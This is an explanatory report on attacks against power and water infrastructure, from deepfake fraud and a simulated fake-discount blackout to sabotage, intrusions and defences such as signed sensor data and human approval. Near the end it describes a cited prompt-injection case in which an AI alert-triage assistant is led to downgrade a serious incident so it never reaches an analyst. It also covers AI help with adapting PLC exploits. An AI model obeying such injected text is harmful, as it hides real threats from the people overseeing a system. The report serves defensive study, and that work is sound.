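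In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were faked versions of senior colleagues. The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors were impersonating senior American officials in AI-generated voice messages. Two months later, US diplomats learned that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians.

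There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a cloned voice or faked video made a utility's operators change a physical process. The official advisories on attacks against American controllers and on the pro-Russian groups instead describe exposed devices and weak passwords.

The fraud cases show that convincing fakes can persuade experienced staff to do something they would normally do only on a superior's orders. But a fake switching command may be easier to detect than a fake payment request, because a dispatcher can compare the instruction with the state of the grid, while an accountant may see no immediate sign that a transfer was wrong. The harm from a switching command is also harder to reverse, since a bank can sometimes stop a transfer the next day but nobody can undo a blackout.

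### A fake discount on electricity

Customers are easier to reach than dispatchers, and they can affect the grid by deciding when to use power. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city’s power grid*, studied an attacker who sends text messages offering a false discount during the evening peak. Unlike an attacker who hijacks appliances and switches them on remotely, this one doesn't have to break into any system.

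In a survey, 5,124 people saw a message offering 50% off electricity from 8 pm to 10 pm. Some participants imagined receiving it from an unknown sender called SMSAlert, and others from a friend. Half of the messages asked the recipient to click on a link. Most participants rated how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 10 ("definitely"). Others said how many friends would have to send it to them before they acted.

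Raman and colleagues don't report a single share of people who would comply or forward the message. The supplement to Raman and colleagues' paper presents the ratings only as charts. The researchers converted each rating x into a probability in three ways:

p = x/10, p = (x/10)² or p = (x/10)³

Someone who answered 5 would therefore have a 50%, 25% or 12.5% chance of complying. The lower figures allow for people who say they will do something and then don't.

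The researchers next simulated social networks of a million people. The attacker sent the message to 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and each recipient considered forwarding it to between one and three friends. After one round of forwarding, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the whole population complied. Leaving out the link increased compliance by 3.4 to 9.8 percentage points, so advice to avoid suspicious links would not protect people from the version without one.

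To estimate the effect on a grid, they built a model of Greater London. The real network's details are secret, so they assumed that cables follow the roads and that every building contains one household. A line switched itself off if the attack raised its peak load by more than 10%:

(P_attack − P_normal) / P_normal > 0.10

Everything beyond that line then lost power. When 15% of households had electric cars and the attacker messaged 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% complied, and between 5.6% and 100% of residents lost power.

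A simplified calculation helps explain this wide range. Suppose a share f of households comply, and each raises its peak demand by a fraction g. The load on a main cable, which serves thousands of homes, then rises by about f × g. If g is 0.5, the main cables stay on until f reaches 20%, when nearly all of them fail together. Below that share, only small cables fail, on streets where several compliant households happen to live.

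The result therefore depends heavily on the cables' spare capacity. The table shows the effect when 17% of people comply and 20% of households have electric cars.

| Extra load each line can carry above its normal peak | Residents without power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

Growth in electric cars can also make the outcome better or worse, depending on whether the grid is upgraded for them. In the simulation, a grid with no upgrades between 2020 and 2025 failed completely when only 5% of people complied. If engineers had already prepared it for the cars expected in 2030, fewer than 20% of residents lost power even when everyone complied.

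### From a stated intention to a blackout

In the survey, people only imagined receiving a message. It didn't measure whether they would notice a real one in time, believe it, remember it at 8 pm and have something worth switching on. The grid was London's, but the participants were online workers from five American cities, paid $0.50 each.

People often don't do what they say they will. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in a 2006 review and found that interventions with a medium-to-large effect on intentions had only about half as large an effect on behaviour. That ratio doesn't translate directly into a number of households, but it supports Raman and colleagues' decision to try lower probabilities. Their cubic conversion is a cautious assumption. It gives a person who answers 5 out of 10 a 12.5% chance of complying, but nobody knows the true rate, which could be as low as 2%.

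Suppose the attacker reaches 30% of the population, 60% of those reached read the message before the peak, half of the readers believe it, and half of the believers use more power. Then 4.5% of the population complies, which is less than half the lowest rate in the London example with 30% initial recipients. These shares are invented, but none is obviously too low.

Reaching 30% of Greater London would also mean messaging nearly three million people. The simulation assumes that the messages arrive, but a telephone company might block a sudden flood of identical texts, and the electricity company would probably hear about the offer from puzzled customers. Raman and colleagues note that sending the messages only minutes before the peak would leave less time for a public warning. Recipients would also have less time to read them.

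Some of their assumptions understate the attack's effect. A person who posts the message publicly could pass it to hundreds of people instead of three, and customers who regularly respond to genuine offers might trust a well-made fake. But the 10% limit overstates the effect, because real cables take time to heat up and many can carry a moderate overload for a while. The model also leaves out any response by the utility, although Raman and colleagues argue that extra generation would not help an overloaded local cable.

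Raman and colleagues' 2019 preprint, an earlier version of the study, helps show how assumptions affect the results. In its simulation, people kept forwarding the message for several hours, and their ratings were used without adjustment. Between 11% and 30% then complied in the main example, and between 7.3% and 100% of residents lost power. The published version allows only one round of forwarding, because a study of a billion sharing events had found that most messages spread no further. Its highest estimate is still a complete blackout, but in that example the attacker starts by messaging 30% of people instead of 20%.

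The same researchers have also applied the idea to road traffic, as Peng (2022) describes in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*. This extends the argument but isn't an independent replication. No later study seems to have sent such messages to real customers and measured their electricity use.

### Reach, belief, decision and physical effect

None of these cases includes a measurement of every step between a false message and physical harm.

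| Case | Reach | Belief | Decision | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremanger video | No published figure | Not measured | None reported | Water release, caused by the intrusion |
| Hacktivist claims | No published figure | Not measured | None reported | Some damage, caused by intrusions |
| Colonial Pipeline | Wide news coverage | Not measured; the shutdown was real | Pipeline stopped; fuel demand up about 40% in five states | Empty filling stations |
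| Energy company fraud, 2019 | One executive | Inferred from the payment | €220,000 transferred | None intended |
| Fake electricity discount | Assumed | Not measured separately | Stated in a survey | Simulated |

The Colonial Pipeline case has the best evidence of decisions and physical effects, but it involved no false message. The fraud involved a false message and a real decision, but no machinery. The discount study covers every step from message to blackout, but only by combining a survey with two simulations, so an error in any of them carries through to the final figure.

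An electricity company could measure more of this without deceiving anyone. It could offer a genuine discount to randomly chosen customers when the grid has ample capacity, then compare their meter readings with those of customers who received no offer. It could also measure the change in load on local cables, and survey customers to find out who had seen the message and who had trusted it. People might respond differently to a fake offer, but the experiment would at least measure how many of those who say "5 out of 10" actually switch something on, which is now a guess.

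## Comparison with physical sabotage and software intrusion

In a simulation, a fake discount on electricity left much of London without power. In real attacks, saboteurs have cut power to whole districts for days with guns and fire, and intruders have cut it for hours by breaking into computers. How much attention manipulation deserves depends partly on how it compares with these methods.

### Gunfire in North Carolina and fire in Berlin

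Shortly after 7 pm on Saturday 3 December 2022, one or more people drove up to two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, broke through the gates and opened fire. More than 45,000 customers (accounts, often covering a whole household) lost power, according to Scripps News' *Power Restored To North Carolina County Affected By Shooting*. WYSU (2022) reported that about 35,000 were still without power on Tuesday. Almost all had it back by 5 pm on Wednesday, so the longest outages lasted about 94 hours. ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved* (2025) says the outage lasted five days in one passage and a week in another, but the 94-hour figure is based on the power company's outage map.

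Officials expected the repairs to cost millions of dollars, according to ENR's *Probes Underway of North Carolina Substation Gunfire Causing Shutdown* (2022). The outage also killed 87-year-old Karin Zoanelli, whose oxygen machine stopped working. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Four years later, investigators had arrested nobody, WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026) reports.

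On 3 January 2026, arsonists in Berlin cut off power to about 45,000 homes and 2,220 businesses in freezing weather by starting a fire at a single site, a bridge that carries power cables over the Teltow Canal (Jones, *Germany*, 2026). The grid operator rerouted power to some districts during the first night, but three days after the fire, about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no power (Stromnetz Berlin, *Power supply restored to more households and businesses*, 2026). The last customers got their power back after around 100 hours, in what Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) calls the longest outage in the city since the war.

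Power returned over a temporary line, and engineers added a second as a reserve. Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) says restoring the original network will take months.

A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility for the Berlin arson attack within days (DW, *Thousands of Berliners without power after arson attack*, 2026). Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) reported in July that investigators had apparently identified suspects. Officials can also suspect the wrong kind of culprit at first. When saboteurs struck substations in two other German states in September 2026, security officials said they could not rule out a foreign power. About a week later, police arrested a 48-year-old man carrying explosives (Associated Press, *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search*, 2026).

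### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms in Poland, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

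At the farms, the intruders used default passwords to reach the controllers and wreck their software. Electricity distributors lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The intruders could probably have stopped generation too, but according to the analyses that CERT Polska cites, losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

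The larger of the two plants heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there began in March 2025, nine months before the intruders tried to erase the data on its computers. Security software blocked the attempt.

The intruders did more at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that both sites used, and explored its systems for a week. At about 7 am on 29 December, they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and for the water treatment it depends on. Staff began restoring the controllers half an hour later, while the intruders were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power.

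Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. The inquiry took more than three months. Resetting the controllers had restarted the plant quickly but erased their logs, and the intruders had disabled the device they had entered through.

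The staff made the same mistake as most operators in the simulator studies, although nobody had falsified their screens. An attack that coincides with maintenance can pass for an accident without any deception.

Experts still disagree about who attacked Poland. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos name a different group with moderate confidence. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Dragos's chief executive, Lee (2026), names ELECTRUM, which he also blames for the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over that blackout, so the dispute seems to be about which Russian agency was responsible for the attack on Poland.

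### What AI changes for intruders

Breaking into a plant used to require someone who understood its controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA in August 2026, describes intruders who use AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The US agencies warn that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such work.

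The agencies think the intruders are probably exploring targets, testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. They give no figures for customers affected or hours lost and, as Greig notes, don't name a culprit. Brian Proctor, an industrial-security executive whom Greig interviewed, thinks disruption would take little effort once this preparation is complete. Proctor's company sells security testing, but his account of the preparation matches the agencies'.

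The intruders disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. This is a minor form of manipulation, because the disguise is meant to make security staff mistake an attack for routine work.

In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude for a harder task. They had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for one model of PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar model. The adapted exploit worked. The final stage cost $535.74 in AI fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days.

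The price does not include most of the effort. An expert had to steer the AI away from dead ends and supply technical details, and the team already had a physical copy of the target. When the researchers tried to extend the exploit, the AI permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concedes that, without AI, the same expert might have finished sooner, spent less and left the controller working.

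The advisory and the experiment seem to disagree about how much expertise AI replaces because they concern different tasks. The intruders in the advisory use published information, known flaws and weak passwords, while Forescout's researchers had to work out how a device behaved without its source code. AI therefore seems to help a beginner most with attacks that were already fairly easy. This may change as models improve. The successful sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had superseded by late 2026, and Forescout notes that newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos find flaws at scale.

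### The same measures for all three

The table compares the methods by their best-documented cases. Stuxnet appears under manipulation because it falsified readings, although it also involved an intrusion.

| Measure | Physical sabotage | Software intrusion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and skill | Moore County: guns and a way through two gates | Smaller Polish plant: a route through another site and a week of exploration | 2019 voice fraud: a convincing phone call; Stuxnet: malware in the controllers and detailed knowledge of the plant |
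| Published cost | Moore County: repairs expected to cost millions of dollars | Forescout: $536 in AI fees for one stage, plus experts' time | 2019 voice fraud: €220,000 stolen |
| Reach | Berlin: one district, from one bridge | Poland: more than 30 sites in a day | Stuxnet: about 1,000 centrifuges at one site |
| Customers and longest outage | Moore County: over 45,000, about 94 hours; Berlin: about 47,000, around 100 hours | Ukraine, 2015: about 225,000, six hours; Poland: none | Stuxnet: no public supply involved |
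| Detection | Berlin: immediate | Smaller Polish plant: staff saw the stoppage at once but blamed a contractor | Stuxnet: an outside company found it after years |
| Attribution | Moore County: no arrests in four years | Poland: experts name different groups | Pro-Russian hacktivists: they claim attacks themselves, sometimes falsely |
| Repair | Berlin: four days to restore supply, months to rebuild | Smaller Polish plant: staff reloaded the controllers from backups | Stuxnet: staff replaced centrifuges without finding the cause |

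The cost figures can't be used to rank the methods because one is a repair bill, another is part of an attacker's expenses, and the third is the proceeds of a fraud. Nobody has published what the saboteurs in Moore County or the intruders in Poland spent.

Multiplying customers by hours gives a better comparison of the harm. If the number without power fell steadily between the published counts, Moore County and Berlin each lost about 3 million customer-hours. In Ukraine, the intruders cut off almost five times as many customers, but even if all of them had waited the full six hours, the total would be only

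225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours

Physical sabotage and software intrusion differ mostly in the repairs they require. After the intrusion in Ukraine, crews could close the undamaged breakers by hand, while the sabotage in Berlin forced the operator to build a new connection. But software can also ruin equipment, as the Polish farms and Forescout's controller show. An intruder who damages many controllers at once might leave a utility without enough spares.

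The Polish attack took far more preparation than firing at a substation seems to require, yet no customers lost power. Intruders accept the extra work because they can attack from another country, strike dozens of sites on the same morning and learn how a grid works for next time. Customer-hours don't measure these advantages. A saboteur has to be physically present and may be caught, although nobody has yet caught the attackers in Moore County.

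### What incident counts omit

A few well-known cases may not be typical, so a count of many incidents would be useful. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) reviewed security incidents in the process industry, in *Analysis of Cybersecurity-related Incidents in the Process Industry*. Amazu, Baldissone and Demichela (2025), in *The ‘Human as a Barrier’ in Cybersecurity Incident Response*, report the result for 23 infections of plant systems:

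| System infected | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as operators' screens | 12 | 52% |
| Control | 8 | 35% |
| Safety and alarms | 3 | 13% |

The figures record where the malicious software was, not what it did there, so they don't establish that attackers mainly want to deceive operators. Ransomware that locks an operator's screen counts as an infection of a monitoring system, although it shows the operator nothing false. Operators' screens also often run on ordinary office-type computers, which common malware can infect by accident.

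The results also depend on how incidents are counted. The Polish attack could be added to this list as one incident or as more than thirty, which would outnumber all the existing cases. The three shares don't measure how many people were harmed or how many plants could have been attacked, so they can't be turned into a risk. A count of infections also leaves out gunfire, arson, false radio signals and fraudulent phone calls.

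Some intrusions never appear on lists of incidents because nobody recognises them. The stoppage at the smaller Polish plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error if it had happened on a different day. Lee writes that too many industrial companies cannot identify the cause of an incident because they record too little of what happens on their plant networks.

Lee also cites Dragos's own report, in which companies with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it may be better prepared in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Poor records would hide manipulation even more than ransomware, because ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand money.

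### Two ways to cause a surge in demand

An attacker who wants a sudden rise in electricity demand can take over people's appliances or mislead the people themselves. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studied what happens when an attacker hijacks internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on together. If demand suddenly exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage. The extra current can also overload a line, which then switches off and shifts its load to other lines. In one simulation of the Polish grid in summer 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused a chain of failures that cut off 86% of the load.

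Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated similar attacks on a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and modelled its protective equipment in more detail. When the frequency falls too far, this equipment automatically disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. The attacks could split the grid and force such disconnections, but in a wide variety of cases the protections prevented a complete blackout.

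The Polish attack gives this reply some support from a working grid. Losing a power plant upsets the balance between supply and demand much as adding an equal load does. CERT Polska's finding that the grid could have withstood losing all 30 farms suggests that it had a reasonable reserve that day. This doesn't refute the 2018 simulation, which used data from a different season and whose results depended on which lines became overloaded.

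Suppose a grid is carrying 20 gigawatts and each appliance draws 1 kilowatt. A rise of 1% then requires

200 megawatts ÷ 1 kilowatt = 200,000 appliances

An attacker who controls that many devices can switch them all on within seconds. To get the same rise from a false message, 200,000 people must each switch something on. If 6% of the population acts, as in the earlier example, the message has to circulate among 3.3 million people. Those who act will also do so over many minutes, which gives power plants time to increase their output.

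The fake-discount study examined a different weakness, the limited capacity of local cables. A cable can overload even if demand rises slowly, and disconnecting customers elsewhere doesn't relieve it. Huang and colleagues' reply therefore doesn't settle whether misled customers could black out a neighbourhood.

Customers misled by a false offer are a poor substitute for hijacked appliances in an attack on a national grid, but they might be enough to overload the supply to a few streets. A utility could also stop them more easily, by announcing that the offer is false, whereas a hijacked water heater will keep running until someone regains control of it or cuts its power.

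### Does manipulation replace intrusion?

Manipulation would be most worrying if attackers could use it instead of intrusion, because a utility could then secure every computer and still be exposed. The table sorts the main cases by whether the attacker first needed access to the victim's systems.

| Case | Access needed first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes | Hidden damage to real centrifuges |
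| Falsified displays at American utilities, 2026 | Yes | Real, but nobody has reported what operators did |
| False line fault in an Israeli laboratory | Yes | Operator disconnected simulated customers |
| Norwegian dam video | Yes, to open the valve | Effect of the video not measured |
| Infected emails in Ukraine, 2015 | No | Gave the intruders their access |
| Voice fraud at an energy company, 2019 | None reported | Money stolen |
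| False radio signals to pilots | No | Aborted landings in a simulator |
| Fake electricity discount | No | Blackout in a simulation |

In every case where attackers falsified a plant's own data, they had first broken into its computer systems. They could have avoided this by physically tampering with a sensor, but none of them did. In the cases that needed no access, attackers used deception to steal money or prepare an intrusion, or the deception worked only in a simulation. These cases suggest that manipulation is mostly a step intruders take before or after breaking in.

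Manipulation and software intrusion can also depend on each other, as they did in Ukraine. Better training against phishing emails and better network security would have interrupted the same attack at different points.

The list is too short to rule out manipulation as a replacement for intrusion. Radio signals and phone calls reach pilots and dispatchers without passing through a plant's network, so securing that network won't stop them. Language models that read outside documents may become another route as they gain authority over equipment.

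### Which threat should come first

Some researchers think manipulation will become more important. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Cary and Cebul's study, warns that a model trained on a plant's data could generate false sensor readings that make the plant damage itself or its products. The same techniques could evade machine-learning detectors. In this view, such attacks are attractive to attackers because they can leave equipment intact and leave few traces.

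Both advantages are smaller than they seem. Leaving equipment intact helps an attacker who wants to keep using a false reading, but it also lets the utility recover quickly once someone notices the manipulation. Attackers who want a long outage have good reason to damage equipment, as in Berlin. Manipulation also isn't the only way to avoid being identified. The intruders in Poland erased logs, and the bullet damage at the Moore County substations has not yet led to an arrest.

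The information intruders have been collecting provides a stronger argument. Lee reports that state-backed and criminal groups have stolen configuration files and alarm data and have studied how plants' control loops work. One group spent months doing this across US infrastructure. An attacker needs such information to fake believable readings, but it is just as useful for sending harmful commands, so the thefts don't show which the groups intend.

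The opposing view is that attackers don't need such refined methods while they can reach controllers directly over the internet. Intruders attacked American water utilities this way, and some of the equipment shut down, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Forescout has an interest in drawing attention to advanced attacks, but it also says that attackers still have easier ways to cause many kinds of harm.

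The incidents support this second view for most utilities today. CSET itself calls industrial systems hard to attack and expects machine learning to help mainly attackers who are already skilled. People with much less skill can attack a small waterworks whose controller is on the open internet, and the AI-written scripts described in the August advisory will probably make such attackers more common. Taking that controller off the internet would also prevent a stranger from using it to falsify what the operator sees on screen.

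The order could change for utilities that have already done this. An intruder who still gets in may control only a few sensors, which is when deception adds most to an attack. These utilities are also likely to use more learned models, and an attacker skilled enough to get into their networks may be able to hide the results. Attacks on them may therefore be more deceptive and less likely to appear in the public record than attacks on exposed waterworks.

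## Defences in operational technology: guidance, surveys and exercises

Taking a controller off the public internet keeps most outsiders from reaching it, but an intruder who gets in another way can still falsify a reading. The utility then depends on measures that limit the harm one false reading can do. The best of these work whether the reading goes to a PLC, a machine-learning model or an operator.

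### One false tank level, minute by minute

Suppose the PLC at the town's tank starts the pump when the water is 2 metres deep and stops it at 4 metres. The tank overflows at 5 metres. The pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and customers draw 40, so the level rises by a metre an hour. The pump starts at noon. At 1 pm, when the water is 3 metres deep, an attacker freezes the reading. The PLC never receives a reading of 4 metres, so it keeps the pump running, and without any defence the tank overflows at 3 pm.

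| Defence | When it acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages, which let the PLC reject an altered reading | 1 pm | Tampering with the sensor itself |
| Comparison with flow meters | 1:12 pm | A false level that rises almost as fast as the real one, or false flow readings |
| A phone call to someone who can look at the tank | 1:37 pm | An operator who ignores the alarm, or nobody nearby |
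| A float switch wired directly to the pump | 2:30 pm | A stuck float |
| A four-hour limit on pumping | 4 pm, an hour too late | Any overflow within four hours |

A signature is a code that shows who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. If the attacker changes the reading between the sensor and the PLC, the signature no longer matches and the PLC rejects the message. Engineers then have to decide what the PLC does without a level reading. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow, but the tank will be empty in an hour and a half.

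The flow meters provide a second measurement. They show that the tank is gaining 20 cubic metres an hour, which should raise the level by 20 centimetres in 12 minutes. If the alarm is set to that gap, it sounds at 1:12 pm. An attacker who avoids the alarm by reporting a slightly slower rise can push the water only slightly too high. The comparison fails if the flow readings pass through equipment that the attacker also controls, so the second measurement needs its own path as well as its own sensor. Protected meters provide the same kind of check for a state estimator.

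After the alarm, the operator phones a worker, who reaches the tank in 20 minutes, sees the real level and takes five more minutes to stop the pump. A dispatcher who receives an unexpected call to open a power line can make a similar independent check by ringing the coordinator back on a number from the utility's own list. A caller using a cloned voice can't intercept that return call. The intruders in Ukraine flooded a company's phone line in 2015, so a control room also needs a radio or some other second channel.

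If nobody reacts, the float cuts the pump's power when the water reaches 4.5 metres. It needs no network, operator or PLC. The float is a simple safety system, equipment that brings a process to a safe state independently of the normal controls. In the 2026 campaign against American controllers, intruders disabled shutdown logic inside the controllers, which they could not have done remotely to a float wired directly to the pump. But the float only prevents overflows. If the attacker freezes the reading at 4 metres while the pump is off, the tank will be empty two hours later. A low-level switch could sound an alarm, but starting the pump automatically might send water into a burst pipe, so a person usually has to decide whether to start it.

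The limit on pumping time fails because it has to be long enough for busy days. When customers draw 50 cubic metres an hour, filling the tank takes four hours, and a stricter limit would stop the pump when the town most needs water. Hard limits work better on settings that rarely need to change much. At Oldsmar, a controller that blocked any change that more than doubled the lye setting would have prevented the hundredfold rise, whether an intruder or an employee had caused it.

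The town still needs water after someone exposes the false reading. A worker can read a gauge at the tank and run the pump by hand for two hours, then leave it off for one, repeating the cycle 16 times in 48 hours. One person can't do this for two days, and with three shifts a day, a utility with ten widely separated tanks would need 30 people a day.

Several defences are much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the flow comparison, the phone call and the float each fail one time in ten, independently of one another. The chance that all three fail is

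0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose the utility runs the flow comparison on the PLC, connects the float through it, and expects the operator to phone only when the PLC raises an alarm. An intruder who takes over the PLC defeats all three at once, so the calculation no longer applies.

### Zero trust and false data

Several of these measures appear in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust is an approach to security in which being inside a network does not by itself give a person or device access to anything. Designers who use it assume an intruder is already inside and try to limit what the intruder can do.

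According to the agencies, most OT networks neither authenticate nor encrypt their messages, so an intruder can easily pose as a sensor. The agencies consider signing messages more important than encrypting them, because encryption can delay urgent messages and an expired certificate could make encrypted readings unavailable. If readings are only signed, the plant can keep using them while someone renews the certificate.

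Old devices often can't sign their messages. CISA recommends connecting them through a gateway that adds this protection, although messages between the device and the gateway remain exposed. Where signing is impossible, software can check the timing of messages. If a sensor that normally reports every ten seconds seems to report every five, an impostor may be sending messages alongside it. This check won't catch an attacker who replaces each real message with a false one.

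The agencies also advise utilities to separate safety systems from control systems and to decide, for each value in a PLC, which users and programs may read it and which may change it. A program that records tank levels, for example, does not need permission to change the level at which the pump stops. Each network zone should be able to keep its critical functions running when it is cut off from the rest.

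Strict access rules can be dangerous if they lock out an operator in an emergency. The agencies therefore want utilities to keep emergency "break-glass" accounts that are short-lived and closely audited. The auditing matters because an attacker who obtains such an account may be able to bypass many of the other controls.

The advice on when to shut down depends on where the intruder is. A compromised safety network may justify stopping the process, because stopping puts the utility's money at risk instead of lives. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may be able to keep running.

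Zero trust makes it harder to insert false data from elsewhere on the network, but a sensor that an attacker has tampered with will still send false readings with valid signatures, and a broken sensor may do the same. The utility therefore still needs a second measurement to check the sensor's readings.

### Guidance on learned models

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set out four principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies ask owners to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". CyberScoop gives the example of a water plant where a model might misinterpret odd sensor readings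 and give advice that changes the chemical dose, even though every security control is intact.

The agencies advise owners to prepare for drift by setting limits on safe behaviour and returning to conventional automation when a model performs too poorly. If a model scheduled the town's pump around forecast demand, the town could go back to controlling the pump by the fixed levels of 2 and 4 metres. An attacker could trigger this switch by making the model perform badly, but the town would lose only the savings from better scheduling.

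The agencies also recommend regularly refining models with new plant data while watching for poisoning. They don't explain how to tell drift from an attack, which is the main difficulty for a detector that learns from recent readings. The testbed results favour retraining only when a separate check indicates drift, but that check needs some data that the attacker can't alter.

Operators may also be unable to tell why a model gave an answer. The agencies suggest that operators request documentation of how a model reaches its decisions and that owners explore tools that explain them, but they call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for OT. Even an accurate explanation of a model's reasoning can mislead operators if the input is false, as when a model explains that a pump should run because the level is 3 metres, but the level reading is wrong.

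Staff who rely on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it, so the agencies want training to include checking a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or the operator's own senses.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no permanent connection back, so that an attacker who takes over the model can't use it to enter the plant. But this one-way link doesn't protect the model from false readings, and an operator may still act on the model's advice.

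An example in the guidance shows how easily an assessment can overlook deception. A fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The example lists only one operational risk, replacing equipment too early. The company would also need to consider a missed failure, which an attacker could try to cause by falsifying the vibration readings.

The agencies leave the hardest technical questions to others. They note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, that AI may not meet the safety certification some plants require, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions. All of their advice is voluntary, and it sets no numerical limits for drift or false alarms, which would differ between a water tank and a power station.

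### Human approval as a defence

CISA and its partners want people involved in critical decisions. A person's approval protects a plant only if that person has independent evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse. Suppose a model recommends leaving the town's pump on because the tank holds 3 metres of water. If the operator checks the HMI and sees the same frozen reading, the approval adds no protection. A camera pointed at a gauge on the tank would let the operator check the level independently.

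The time needed can be written as

time to notice + time to check + time to act < time until harm

In the tank example, the left side is 12 + 20 + 5 = 37 minutes. The tank overflows 120 minutes after the reading freezes, so the operator has time to spare. If an overloaded power line would switch itself off in five minutes, a 20-minute check would take too long, and the utility would need an automatic limit. The agencies similarly warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators know about it.

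Waiting for permission can also delay a response. An operator who needs a manager's approval to stop a pump may not get it before the tank overflows. The zero-trust guidance recommends specifying in advance who may disconnect systems and when they should do so. The checks on agents' commands described earlier avoid this delay because a program refuses the command, but they also need data that the attacker hasn't falsified.

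Conventional security tests also don't usually reveal whether human approval works as a safeguard. In a penetration test, hired experts attack a system with its owner's permission, usually to find out whether they can gain access or control. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that such tests can miss attacks in which nobody breaks in. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an AI assistant that sorts security alerts downgrade a serious incident. The incident never reaches a human analyst, even though every server and password remains secure.

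They therefore count an attack as successful if it makes the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. To avoid counting every mistake as an attack, they require a realistic route for the attacker, stated assumptions about the attacker's abilities, and observable behaviour that violates a stated objective. A model may respond differently each time, so testers should report how often the attack works.

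Allahbakhsh and colleagues list interactions between people and models as one route of attack, and human confirmation as one defence. A test should therefore include the person who gives approval. For the town's tank, the objective might be to keep the water between 1 and 5 metres while an attacker falsifies one sensor. The testers would count how often the model and the operator together let the tank overflow. A model that often gave bad advice could pass because operators always caught it, even if a better model failed because its operators had stopped checking.

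Such a test needs many runs, because even if none of 20 independent runs ended in an overflow, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Operators would also have to be unaware of which runs contained an attack. The paper proposes definitions and a procedure, illustrated with an invented assistant, but doesn't measure whether such tests predict failures in working plants.

People sometimes notice attacks that their tools miss. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, Dragos found that 30% of the incidents it investigated in 2025 began with a "hunch" that something was wrong. In most cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells monitoring that would record such data, but investigators at the smaller Polish plant had the same problem.

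### Running by hand for two days

Many plants don't know how long they could manage without their central controls. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners in 2026. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports how they answered when asked whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours:

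| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Don't know | 40% |

The remaining 11% presumably said no or gave another answer.

Security leaders seemed far more confident in a separate survey. If attackers compromised the entire office network, 38% expected production to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and the other 62% expected it to continue temporarily on manual controls. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many leaders answered.

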